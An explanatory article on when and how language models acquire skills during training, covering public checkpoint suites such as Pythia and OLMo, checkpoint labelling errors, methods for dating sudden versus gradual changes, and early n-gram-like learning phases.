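# Sudden and gradual skill acquisition across the training checkpoints of language models

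## What are training checkpoints, and which models have released them?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, in a very large number of small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at a known point during training. Developers save checkpoints mainly to restart a run after a crash, and most never publish them. A family of models released with many checkpoints is called a checkpoint suite. Anyone can load a checkpoint from, say, a tenth of the way through a run and give it the same tests as the finished model.

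Researchers use these suites to find out when a model first makes verbs agree with their subjects, copies a name from earlier in a passage, adds two numbers or recalls a capital city. Some abilities appear within a small fraction of the run, while others build up over most of it. Early checkpoints and small, briefly trained models help researchers forecast how larger runs will perform, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out, but an ability that appears abruptly is hard to forecast this way.

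### How a model trains

Text enters the model as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every position the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually follows. The measure of error is the loss. For a text of N tokens t₁ … t_N it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over all positions. (For a single word, the same quantity is the word's surprisal.) With natural logarithms, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, and a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of one in twenty. Because the loss averages over everything in the text, a model can pick up a particular skill with hardly a ripple in it. Checkpoint studies therefore test skills separately.

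Training changes the weights in steps. In each step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of text, works out which direction to change each weight to lower that loss, and moves the weights a little in those directions. The learning rate sets how far they move. It normally rises from near zero during a warm-up, because large moves can destabilize a model whose weights are still close to random, and then falls, which is called decay.

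The initial weights and the order of the training text are random, and a number called the seed determines both. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models, so researchers cannot tell from a single run whether a skill appeared when it did because of the model's design or by chance.

Nearly all the models in this field are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer revises the model's internal description of every token in the text. A layer's attention heads let the model draw information from particular other tokens, such as the subject of a sentence when predicting its verb.

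This kind of training produces a model that continues text, rather than one that answers questions or follows instructions as a chatbot does. To test such a model on addition, a researcher can write a prompt with a few solved examples, such as "3 + 4 = 7, 2 + 6 = 8, 5 + 1 =", and measure the probability that the model assigns to "6" coming next. If the model fails, it may be unable to add, or it may not yet be able to use the examples.

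### From steps to tokens in Pythia

Pythia is a suite of 16 language models from the research group EleutherAI, and researchers have used it heavily to study how models develop during training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe models of eight sizes, from 70 million (70M) to 12 billion (12B) parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed.

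Pythia's checkpoints carry step numbers, and the conversion to tokens is simple because every size uses the same batch. One step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens, or about 2.1 million.

Step 512 therefore comes after 1.07 billion tokens, step 1,000 after 2.1 billion, and the last step, 143,000, after 299.9 billion. The standard Pile holds 334 billion tokens, so training on it covers slightly less than one pass. The deduplicated version holds 207 billion, so training covers about one and a half passes.

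Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model. They saved the weights at step 0, before any training, then at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step from step 1,000 onwards. The doubling steps put ten checkpoints into the first 0.4% of the run, when models change fastest. There are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between steps 1,000 and 2,000. These gaps are inconvenient because *Learning to Read Out* reports that Pythia's readout, the final set of weights that turns a model's internal activations into scores for tokens, reorganizes most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training.

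The learning rate is also still rising in these early steps. Pythia's warm-up ends at step 1,430, or three billion tokens. The rate then follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, according to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*. Every checkpoint up to and including step 1,000 therefore comes from the warm-up, so any skill that appears in those checkpoints appears while the size of the updates is still growing. The peak learning rate ranges from 0.001 for the 70M model to 0.00012 for the 12B model.

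Step numbers are not directly comparable across suites. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the checkpoints it used from the 7B OLMo-2 model, part of the Allen Institute for AI's (Ai2) OLMo family of open models. They follow the model's main pretraining to step 928,646. That run covered about 4 trillion tokens, or a little over four million tokens per step. By step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B has processed roughly twice as many tokens as Pythia has, but it has completed a much smaller fraction of its run. Whether two models learn something at the same time can therefore depend on whether time is measured in steps, tokens, or the fraction of the run completed.

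### What the public suites offer

When Pythia came out, it had unusually many public checkpoints per model. Biderman and colleagues counted those of six earlier model families, using the model with the fewest in each family, and found 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM, 2 for OPT and one for each of the others. More importantly, Pythia models of all sizes are trained on the same text in the same order within each version of the data, and EleutherAI supplies the tools to reconstruct each batch. Researchers can therefore check exactly what text a model had been trained on before it acquired a skill, and can even change that text and retrain. To measure the effect on gender bias, Biderman and colleagues resumed training from checkpoints near the end of the run, with most masculine pronouns in the remaining text replaced by feminine ones.

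Pythia's models differ in shape as well as scale, which complicates comparisons between sizes. The 410M model has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, while the larger 1B model has 16 layers with 8 heads each, a third as many heads in total. The model names are also slightly misleading, because they count the parameters of the input and output vocabulary. Without those, the 70M model has 19 million parameters. Biderman and colleagues recommend using this smaller count to measure size.

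Pythia's other weakness is its limited training data. The models were trained on 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what OLMo-2 7B processed, and the Pile dates from 2020. Models of this size will therefore seem unable to learn a skill that requires a trillion tokens or kinds of text that the Pile lacks. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which skills emerge, left out the Pythia models below 410M because they performed so poorly.

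*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds repeated runs to the original Pythia suite. It includes nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M, for a total of ten per size with the original runs, and each new run has the usual 154 checkpoints. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and the makeup of the batches. For the 160M model, EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* card lists six more runs that separate the two, with three varying only the order of the data and three varying only the initial weights. The repeated runs cover only small models. On several of the harder benchmarks, including the WinoGrande test of pronoun resolution, van der Wal and colleagues found that every size performed at chance level, so these runs can't show when the skills those benchmarks test emerge.

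Van der Wal and colleagues review older sets of repeated runs. MultiBERTs consists of 25 seeds of BERT-base, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap. Only five of those runs have intermediate checkpoints, and results from them may not hold for models that predict the next token. Karamcheti and colleagues released ten runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at two sizes, with 600 checkpoints each. That is more checkpoints per run than Pythia has, but two sizes give little evidence about the effect of model size. Madaan and colleagues trained ten seeds of Llama 2 at 7B and analysed 21 checkpoints, which they have not published.

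Researchers use OLMo to study larger models and longer training. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 public checkpoints for one OLMo model, spread over a long pretraining stage and a shorter second stage called mid-training, in which the developers train on a smaller, selected mixture of text. The two stages make OLMo well suited to studying changes near the end of a run. For the 1B and 7B OLMo-2 models, Ai2 repeated the final phase on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens, and Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used three public checkpoints from these repeats in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*.

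OLMo has fewer checkpoints from early in training than Pythia. OLMo-2's public checkpoints begin before step 1,000, but they don't follow a doubling schedule like Pythia's, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* uses none before step 1,000. By then the model has processed about four billion tokens, which is past the end of Pythia's warm-up. For OLMo-3, the same study uses a checkpoint at step 0 and then none until step 1,000. It is therefore easier to study what a model learns in its first billion tokens with Pythia.

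Amber and Crystal, from the LLM360 project, are both 7B models, but Amber was trained mainly on natural language, while Crystal's training data leans towards code. Comparing their checkpoints can therefore show whether the data changes the order in which models learn skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* makes this comparison with about 20 checkpoints from each model.

A small release from 2026 fills part of the gap in Pythia's early record. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* accompanies a paper on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Early in training, the 160M model does worse than chance on this task for a while. The retrained model has a checkpoint every 50 steps through that period and performs worst at step 2,850. The original suite's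 checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000 are too far apart to locate this low point. The new run covers only the first 10,000 steps. Because it has its own seed, it is a separate example of how a Pythia model behaves in that window rather than a record of the original run.

| Suite | Models and training data | Seeds per size | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B, eight sizes; the Pile, standard and deduplicated; 300 billion tokens | 1 | 154 per model: step 0, doubling steps to 512, then every 1,000 |
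| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M, five sizes; standard Pile; 300 billion tokens | 10 | 154 per run, at the same steps |
| Pythia-160M retrained | 160M; deduplicated Pile; about 21 billion tokens | 1 | Every 50 steps through an early transition |
| GPT-2 runs (Karamcheti and colleagues) | 124M and 355M | 10 runs in all | 600 per run |
| MultiBERTs | BERT-base only | 25 | 28 intermediate checkpoints, for 5 of the runs |
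| OLMo-1 | 7B; Ai2's Dolma collection | 1 | Include the end of the first pass through the data |
| OLMo-2 | 1B, 7B and 13B; about 4 trillion tokens at 7B | 1, plus three reshuffled final phases at 1B and 7B | At 7B, from before step 1,000 to step 928,646, then the final phases |
| OLMo-3 | 7B | 1 | Step 0 to step 1,413,814, then two later stages |
| Amber and Crystal | 7B each; mainly natural language, and code-oriented | 1 | About 20 of each used in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* |

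### Errors in the records

Several checkpoint labels have been wrong or misleading, which can mislead studies of when skills appear. The oldest case is Pythia's first release, now called v0. EleutherAI trained the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models with batches of four million tokens, twice the size used for the others, and therefore with half as many steps. It then renamed their checkpoints to match those of the other models. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-12b-deduped-v0*, "step1000" of the 1.4B model is really step 500. Checkpoints with the same label have seen the same number of tokens but have not had the same number of updates, so a v0 study that compares sizes by step number is comparing them by tokens. The learning rate also fell to zero in the two largest v0 models but only to a tenth of its peak in the rest. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite to remove these differences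 and added the early checkpoints at the same time.

A second problem affects the two smallest models, 14M and 31M. Pythia Paths, an independent set of notes on the suite, reports that until late February 2026 their repositories held models trained on the deduplicated Pile, although EleutherAI had labelled them as standard. EleutherAI's own pages support the core of this. Its project description, as copied by Ecosyste.ms in March 2025, lists both models as standard and deduplicated versions as planned. But on the present card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, the developers write that they trained this model only on the deduplicated Pile. The list of runs in EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection also groups seeds 1 to 9 with the deduplicated model at 14M and 31M, but with the standard original at larger sizes.

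Pythia Paths is the only source for the date of the correction and for the claim that new standard models now have the old names. According to EleutherAI's model card, there is no standard 14M model, which seems to conflict with the nine standard 14M seeds in PolyPythias. If the report is right, the original 14M and 31M runs differ from the other nine runs of the same size in both training data and seed. Comparisons among those nine runs, and comparisons at 70M and above, are unaffected.

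The evidence of a mix-up is stronger for a more widely used model, the deduplicated 2.8B. A test by Kuditipudi and colleagues relies on the fact that language models give slightly higher probability to text they saw late in training than to text they saw early. If the probabilities a model gives to texts rise with the order in which a particular training run used them, the model very likely came from that run. By this test, the 2.8B model that EleutherAI labels as deduplicated matches the training order of the standard Pile (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

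An undated post, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, reaches the same conclusion with a different method. Its author restarted training from the step-0 checkpoint on each version of the data and measured the distance between the resulting weights and the published ones. Training on the standard Pile gave closer weights every time (a distance of 2.36 against 2.63 in the best reproduction). For the 70M deduplicated model, which served as a control, training on the deduplicated Pile gave closer weights, as expected. The author calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive, though together with the p-value it leaves little doubt.

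The same post reports a more basic fault in the standard 2.8B repository, which EleutherAI was repairing at the time. Some of its files held the same weights at every checkpoint, so a researcher who loaded them would see no change in any skill during training. Others held copies of the supposedly deduplicated model, so comparing them with that model would show no difference.

Pythia is not the only model suite with this problem. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that 10 of the 40 intermediate checkpoints it had collected for the multilingual BLOOM models formed byte-for-byte identical pairs. The study discarded both checkpoints in each pair because nothing showed which one was labeled with the correct training step.

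## How can one tell whether a skill arrived suddenly?

With correctly labelled checkpoints, a researcher can give each one the same test and plot the scores against training time. If a skill arrives suddenly, the curve should stay flat and then climb steeply. However, the same training run can produce a steep or gentle curve, depending on how the researcher scores the answers, what goes on the horizontal axis, how far apart the checkpoints are and how many different test items go into each average.

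"Sudden" can only mean fast compared with the rest of the run, because training changes the weights a little at a time. Researchers call fast changes breakthroughs, breaks, emergence or phase transitions, a term from physics for changes such as freezing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal representations, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous. A report of a phase transition may therefore not be a claim that a skill jumped.

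### Finding the break

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of how BERT models learn grammar, use a simple formula to date the start of a change. For a score f at training step t, and a distance Δ that the researcher chooses,

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximizes [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps and the second is the gain over the previous Δ steps. The difference is largest where a flat curve turns upwards. Here is an invented series, from a test with two possible answers per question, with Δ = 1,000:

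| Step | Accuracy (%) | Gain since last checkpoint | Next gain minus last gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | | |
| 2,000 | 51 | 1 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 52 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 54 | 2 | **14** |
| 5,000 | 70 | 16 | −2 |
| 6,000 | 84 | 14 | −10 |
| 7,000 | 88 | 4 | −2 |
| 8,000 | 90 | 2 | |

The break is at step 4,000, when the model is still barely better than guessing. For a measure that falls as the model improves, such as loss, the researcher has to reverse its sign before applying the formula. Otherwise the formula gives the point where the fall levels off.

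The formula returns a step for every curve, however gentle. Suppose a second model scores 50, 55, 60, 66, 71, 76, 81 and 86 at the same checkpoints. Its break is at step 3,000, but the bend there is only one point, which sampling error alone could produce on a test of 1,000 questions. So the size of the bend matters as well as its timing. The choice of Δ matters too, since a small Δ picks up noise and a large one makes the timing less precise. Where no checkpoint lies at the right distance, Chen and colleagues estimate the missing score from neighbouring checkpoints.

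### How the answers are scored

Most of the debate about sudden skills has been about how to score them, and it began with model size rather than training time. A 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that large models have and small ones lack. Wei's later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, adds that these abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

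In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produces most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For a ten-token answer:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of an exact match | Expected number of wrong tokens |
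|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 |

The model improves steadily, with the number of wrong tokens falling by the same amount from each row to the next. But exact-match accuracy stays close to zero for most of the way, and about 70% of its total gain comes between the last two rows. A small test makes the early part look even flatter, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.001 will get none of 100 problems right about nine times out of ten.

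Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. After generating more test problems, they also found that even the smallest models scored above chance. Two scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks. One was exact match, and the other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise.

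All this evidence compares models of different sizes, but the arithmetic is the same for checkpoints of one model. The arithmetic depends on errors being independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not. If a model tended to get either every token right or every token wrong, exact match would closely track the per-token score, with little distortion.

Critics reply that a score may improve smoothly because it measures something other than the skill. If the right sum is 8,234 and a model answers 1,234, it is off by 7,000, though only one digit is wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a similar objection to the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Take questions with four options, where the right answers are evenly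 spread. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a quarter scores a much better 0.75, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. The Brier score could therefore improve smoothly because a model is becoming less overconfident, before it has any ability to pick the right answer.

Some jumps remain under a different score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the claim that emergent abilities disappear under other metrics, pointing to tasks including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaces exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, averaged over the test. This score still requires every token to be good, but it has no cut-off between right and wrong. Results from training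 runs with different seeds still fell into two clusters, so the cut-off can't fully explain the gap between runs that acquire a skill and runs that don't.

Chen and colleagues made the same check over training time. They had measured grammar by counting how often a model gave the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. They then used the grammatical sentence's share of the two probabilities, p/(p + q), where p is the probability of the grammatical sentence and q that of the ungrammatical one. When this share rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the count changes from wrong to right, but the share itself barely changes. For the model's attention to related words, they replaced a count of correct guesses with the amount of attention on the right word. Both continuous scores still rose sharply. A jump that appears only in exact-match accuracy is therefore weak evidence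 of a sudden change in the model. The evidence is much stronger if the jump also appears in a continuous score that really tracks the skill.

### What goes on the horizontal axis

Every training step has the same width on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis steps 1,000 to 2,000 take up as much room as steps 50,000 to 100,000, because each doubling of the step number has the same width.

The same drop in loss can look sudden or gradual depending on the plot's horizontal axis. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists losses for Pythia-160M of 11.04 at step 2, 9.32 at step 64, 6.57 at step 512, 5.43 at step 1,000 and 4.32 at step 4,000. On a linear axis running to step 143,000, this decline fits in the first 3% of the plot and looks sudden. On a logarithmic axis, it is spread over eleven doublings of the step number and looks gradual. The steepest part also changes, from steps 8 to 16 when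 measured per step to steps 512 to 1,000 when measured per doubling.

A logarithmic axis makes changes late in training look abrupt. A skill that improves steadily from step 50,000 to step 100,000 takes about a third of Pythia's run to develop, but on a logarithmic axis it spans only one of the run's roughly seventeen doublings. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, describes the typical plot of an emergent ability as having computing power on a logarithmic scale, with performance that is trivial at first and then increases sharply. A score that rose in proportion to computing power would have much the same shape on that plot.

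Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition without using a logarithmic axis. They trained a model of 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and tracked measures such as the length of its words and how many of them were real. These measures showed a distinct transition on a linear axis, while the loss curve did not. But the transition came early in training, where a linear axis squeezes changes together, so the result is weaker evidence against an effect of the axis than it seems.

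Plotting a skill against training steps can mislead, because some steps move the weights much further than others. If the steps suddenly became longer, a skill could seem to arrive abruptly when the model was only moving faster along the same path. Chen and colleagues therefore replotted their curves against the size of the weights, the weights' distance from their initial values, and the approximate length of the path travelled. The transitions were still abrupt on all three. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* uses the model's loss as the axis instead. This makes it possible to compare models that learn at different speeds, but it doesn't directly show how long a change took.

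### What happens between checkpoints

No choice of axis can recover what happened between two checkpoints. If a Pythia model fails a test at step 1,000 and passes it at the next checkpoint, step 2,000, it may have acquired the skill in one step, or improved a little in each of the thousand. A plot joins the two points with a straight line in either case. The researcher has only an upper limit on how long the change took, in this case 1,000 steps. (The densely saved rerun of Pythia-160M lowers that limit for one early stretch.)

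The public MultiBERTs checkpoints were too far apart for Chen and colleagues to see when attention to grammar rose. Even in their own runs, several improvements in using shorter and longer contexts seemed to happen together, and they could not tell whether these were simultaneous or came one after another between checkpoints.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* uses checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart, which would be about 9,500 steps in Pythia. Two skills that appear within the same gap get the same date. The study is about the order in which skills appear. Checkpoints this widely spaced can show that order when the skills appear far apart, but they can't show whether any one skill arrived abruptly.

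### Absolute and relative thresholds

To compare the order in which a model learns skills, researchers need to assign each skill a single checkpoint. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* defines this emergence point in two ways. With an absolute threshold, it is the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds a fixed level, such as 80%. With a relative threshold, it is the first checkpoint where accuracy reaches a given fraction of the model's best score on that task.

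In the invented series above, the break is at step 4,000, but an absolute threshold of 80% puts it at step 6,000 and one of 60% puts it at step 5,000. A relative threshold of half the best score is 45%, which the model passes at step 1,000 by guessing. Relative thresholds have a more general problem with weak models. If one model eventually reaches 90% on a task and another only 10%, half of the best score is 45% for the first and 5% for the second, so the weaker model may well "emerge" first without ever being able to do the task. The study suggests that this is why the order of skills differs much more between models under relative thresholds.

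If a model never reaches an absolute threshold on a skill, that skill has no emergence point, and the study puts all such skills together at the end of the order. Noise can also push accuracy over the threshold once by chance, so the study repeats its analysis requiring accuracy to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row. Under either definition, slow and fast improvements can both have an emergence point, so having one is not evidence that a skill arrived suddenly.

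### Abrupt changes inside a smooth average

Averaging can also hide jumps. Suppose a model learns to answer one more question on a 100-question test every thousand steps, and learns each one in a single step. Its average score rises in what looks like a straight line. Averaging over seeds has the same effect if the runs jump at different times.

The usual remedy is to look at items separately. For example, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares a model's predictions for each token in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after one transition. This works if the researcher already knows when to look. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra wanted to find jumps without choosing a skill or a time in advance.

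Their method, POLCA, follows the loss on each token separately. It then divides each change in that loss among different directions in which the weights moved. Training changes all the weights at once, but one can describe the overall movement as a sum of movements in perpendicular directions, just as a walk north-east combines a walk north with a walk east. For a small movement, the part of the change in a token's loss that belongs to direction b is roughly

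(slope of the token's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b).

POLCA adds a correction for the curvature of the loss. Summing these parts over training gives each token a separate curve in every direction, called its projected loss.

To choose the directions, Kangaslahti and colleagues go through a series of checkpoints, find the direction in which the overall loss has the greatest curvature at each one, and remove any overlap with those already chosen. They drop directions along which the average loss rose over the run, since these reflect back-and-forth swings in the weights more than learning. For each remaining direction, a clustering algorithm groups the tokens whose curves have similar shapes. The researchers then apply the break formula. A group has a "hidden breakthrough" if its average break comes after the overall loss has flattened.

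They first tried this on a model of nine million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They expected it to learn to handle each digit of the answer and to carry a one from the column to the right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely recovered the digit skills but not carrying. In the best group for carrying, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% when they used POLCA. After step 1,000, where the overall loss flattened, none of the groups based on ordinary loss had a hidden breakthrough, while 35.5% of POLCA's groups did.

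The second model had 40 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions left after filtering, 22 had at least one group that a simple grammatical pattern could describe. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Its projected loss dropped abruptly, while its ordinary loss fell smoothly. Groups based on ordinary loss showed abrupt changes only very early in training.

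The arithmetic result is stronger than the Wikipedia result because the right grouping was known beforehand, whereas Kangaslahti and colleagues refined the Wikipedia labels by hand after seeing the groups. The results also depend heavily on the choice of directions. With random directions, the best carrying group was still 90% pure, but only 3% of groups had hidden breakthroughs. If their code applies the break formula to falling losses as printed, without reversing the sign, it dates the end of each drop, and some of the breakthroughs counted as late would have started before step 1,000.

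Projected loss can drop suddenly without a sudden improvement in what the model can do. The ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth, so a researcher who tested those predictions at each checkpoint would still see a gradual curve. Gradual improvement may therefore consist of many abrupt changes in particular directions, at least in small models. Testing this in larger models will be difficult because POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured their arithmetic model at least every 20 steps and their Wikipedia model every 200, much more often than Pythia's checkpoints allow for most of the run.

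## What do models predict before they learn grammar?

Pythia-160M's loss roughly halves in its first 1,000 steps. Much of what a model learns at this stage is how common each word is and which words tend to follow which. Researchers describe this learning with n-gram models, which are far simpler than neural networks. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it, using nothing but counts from a collection of text:

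P(word | context) = (times the word follows the context) / (times the context occurs).

A unigram model (n = 1) uses no context, so it assigns each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. A bigram model uses the preceding word, and a 5-gram model uses the preceding four.

### One sentence, three predictions

Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the old wooden cabinet". The three models might predict the following (the percentages are invented):

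| Model | Words it uses | Some likely next words |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | None | "the" 5%, "of" 3%, "and" 3% |
| Bigram | "cabinet" | "and" 9%, "minister" 7%, "is" 4% |
| 5-gram | "the old wooden cabinet" | "in" 15%, "was" 12%, "is" 6% |

The unigram model makes the same prediction everywhere. The bigram model uses only the word "cabinet", and many of its counts for that word come from phrases like "cabinet ministers", so it can't distinguish furniture from government. The 5-gram model can, because its context includes "wooden". But the verb should be "are" or "were" to agree with the subject, "keys", which lies outside the four words that the 5-gram model uses. A 7-gram model would include "keys", but that exact phrase is so rare that there would be almost nothing to count, so predicting the right verb in new sentences requires something other than counting longer phrases.

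### From commas to phrases

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124M-parameter GPT-2 model five times and saved 222 checkpoints from each run. At step 0, the models continued text with random words. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, they repeated common phrases, and 86.5% of their continuations contained "of the first". By step 10,000, they mostly wrote coherent sentences, such as "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

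Chang and colleagues also compared the models' surprisal with that of n-gram models on a million tokens of unseen text. The match with unigrams peaked around step 1,000, followed by the matches with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams in that order.

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that image classifiers also rely first on simple statistics, such as the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together, and use more complicated patterns only later. This tendency is called the distributional simplicity bias.

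Belrose, Pope and colleagues extend the idea to text in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They represent each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place assigned to that token. The average of the entry for "cabinet" over many texts is the frequency of "cabinet". Multiplying that entry by the entry for "minister" at the next position gives 1 only where "cabinet minister" occurs, so the average product is the frequency of the pair. Averages of single entries therefore correspond to unigrams and averages of pairwise products to bigrams, and Belrose and colleagues prove that the correspondence continues for longer sequences.

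They then generated nonsense text from the unigram and bigram counts of Pythia's training data, and measured the loss of Pythia's checkpoints on it. On words in random order, no model can do better than one that predicts from word frequencies alone, and a model that predicts real sentences does worse. The loss on both kinds of nonsense was lowest between steps 64 and 256, first for the unigram text, and then rose until about step 1,000 because the models had begun to predict more structure than the nonsense contained.

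The loss then fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to a different skill, inferring from the start of a passage what the rest will be like. Late checkpoints of Pythia-12B predicted the nonsense better the further into it they got, whereas early checkpoints predicted it equally well from start to end. The loss did not rise and fall in this way on text generated from 3-gram and 4-gram counts.

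All of this happens during or just after Pythia's warm-up, so the rising learning rate might have caused it. Belrose and colleagues tested this by training 14M and 70M models with a warm-up ten times as long, and found no consistent change in the shape of the curves.

*Position* (2026) points out that networks may learn certain patterns first because they are frequent, not because they are simple. The two explanations are hard to separate in natural text, because a short sequence is always at least as common as any longer one that contains it.

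### Three heuristics and 1,418 checkpoints

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the broadest study of this progression. It covers 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14M to 12B parameters, including Pythia, PolyPythias and the GPT-2 runs by Karamcheti and colleagues. To test whether the order is specific to transformers, Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 small models, six each with the Pythia transformer, RWKV and Mamba architectures. RWKV and Mamba keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads to retrieve information from particular earlier tokens.

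For the test, they took sentences from the web, removed any that occurred in the models' training data, and chose one random word from each, always the fifth or later. This gave 77,999 words for the main analysis and 39,474 for checking it. They counted n-grams in each model's training text. If a word had never followed a given context there, they dropped the earliest word of the context and multiplied the new estimate by 0.4, repeating as needed.

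In every group of models, the correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first, followed by those with longer n-grams, in order of length. The earlier correlations fell as the later ones rose, and they fell furthest in the larger models. The three architectures behaved similarly. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two of the 18 small models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93.

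N-gram probabilities also correlate with each other, since a common word tends to be likely in most contexts. To separate their effects, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a formula to each checkpoint:

log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ log P₁(word) + b₂ log P₅(word) + b₃ s(word).

Here P is the model's probability, P₁ and P₅ are the unigram and 5-gram probabilities, and s is the semantic similarity between the word and the words before it. The similarity is calculated from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. "Drawer" would score higher than "banana" after a sentence about a cabinet. The sizes of b₁, b₂ and b₃ show how closely the predictions follow each heuristic when the other two are held constant.

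The weights changed in three phases. First, the weight on word frequency rose sharply, and the weight on similarity rose with it, while the 5-gram weight stayed at or slightly below zero. Then the frequency weight fell as the 5-gram weight climbed. Finally, all three levelled off. Frequency kept some influence, so even late in training the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts alone would predict. Similarity also kept some influence of its own.

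The timing of the phases varied more than their order. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later. The models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, generally entered them after fewer steps than the Pythia models, although each of their steps covered a quarter as many tokens.

### What "98% of the variance" means

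Together, the three heuristics explain 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities, depending on the model, during a brief period early in training when the influence of word frequency peaks. The share then drops sharply, but after step 128 it stays at or above 50% in every model.

A high figure means that the heuristics reproduce the model's probabilities, which at the peak are still poor predictions of text. It doesn't show that the model looks anything up in a table of counts, because a network can arrive at similar probabilities in other ways.

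The figure is weak evidence about grammar because most of the variance comes from very large differences in probability. A common word can be many thousands of times as likely as a rare one, while the choice between "is" and "are" usually depends on a much smaller difference. Suppose that the natural logarithms of a model's probabilities have a standard deviation of 3. A formula that explains 98% of the variance leaves errors with a standard deviation of 3 × √0.02, or about 0.42, so it is typically off by a factor of e^0.42, or about 1.5. That is enough to turn a 55 to 45 preference for "are" into a preference for "is". A formula that explains 50% of the variance is typically off by a factor of about eight.

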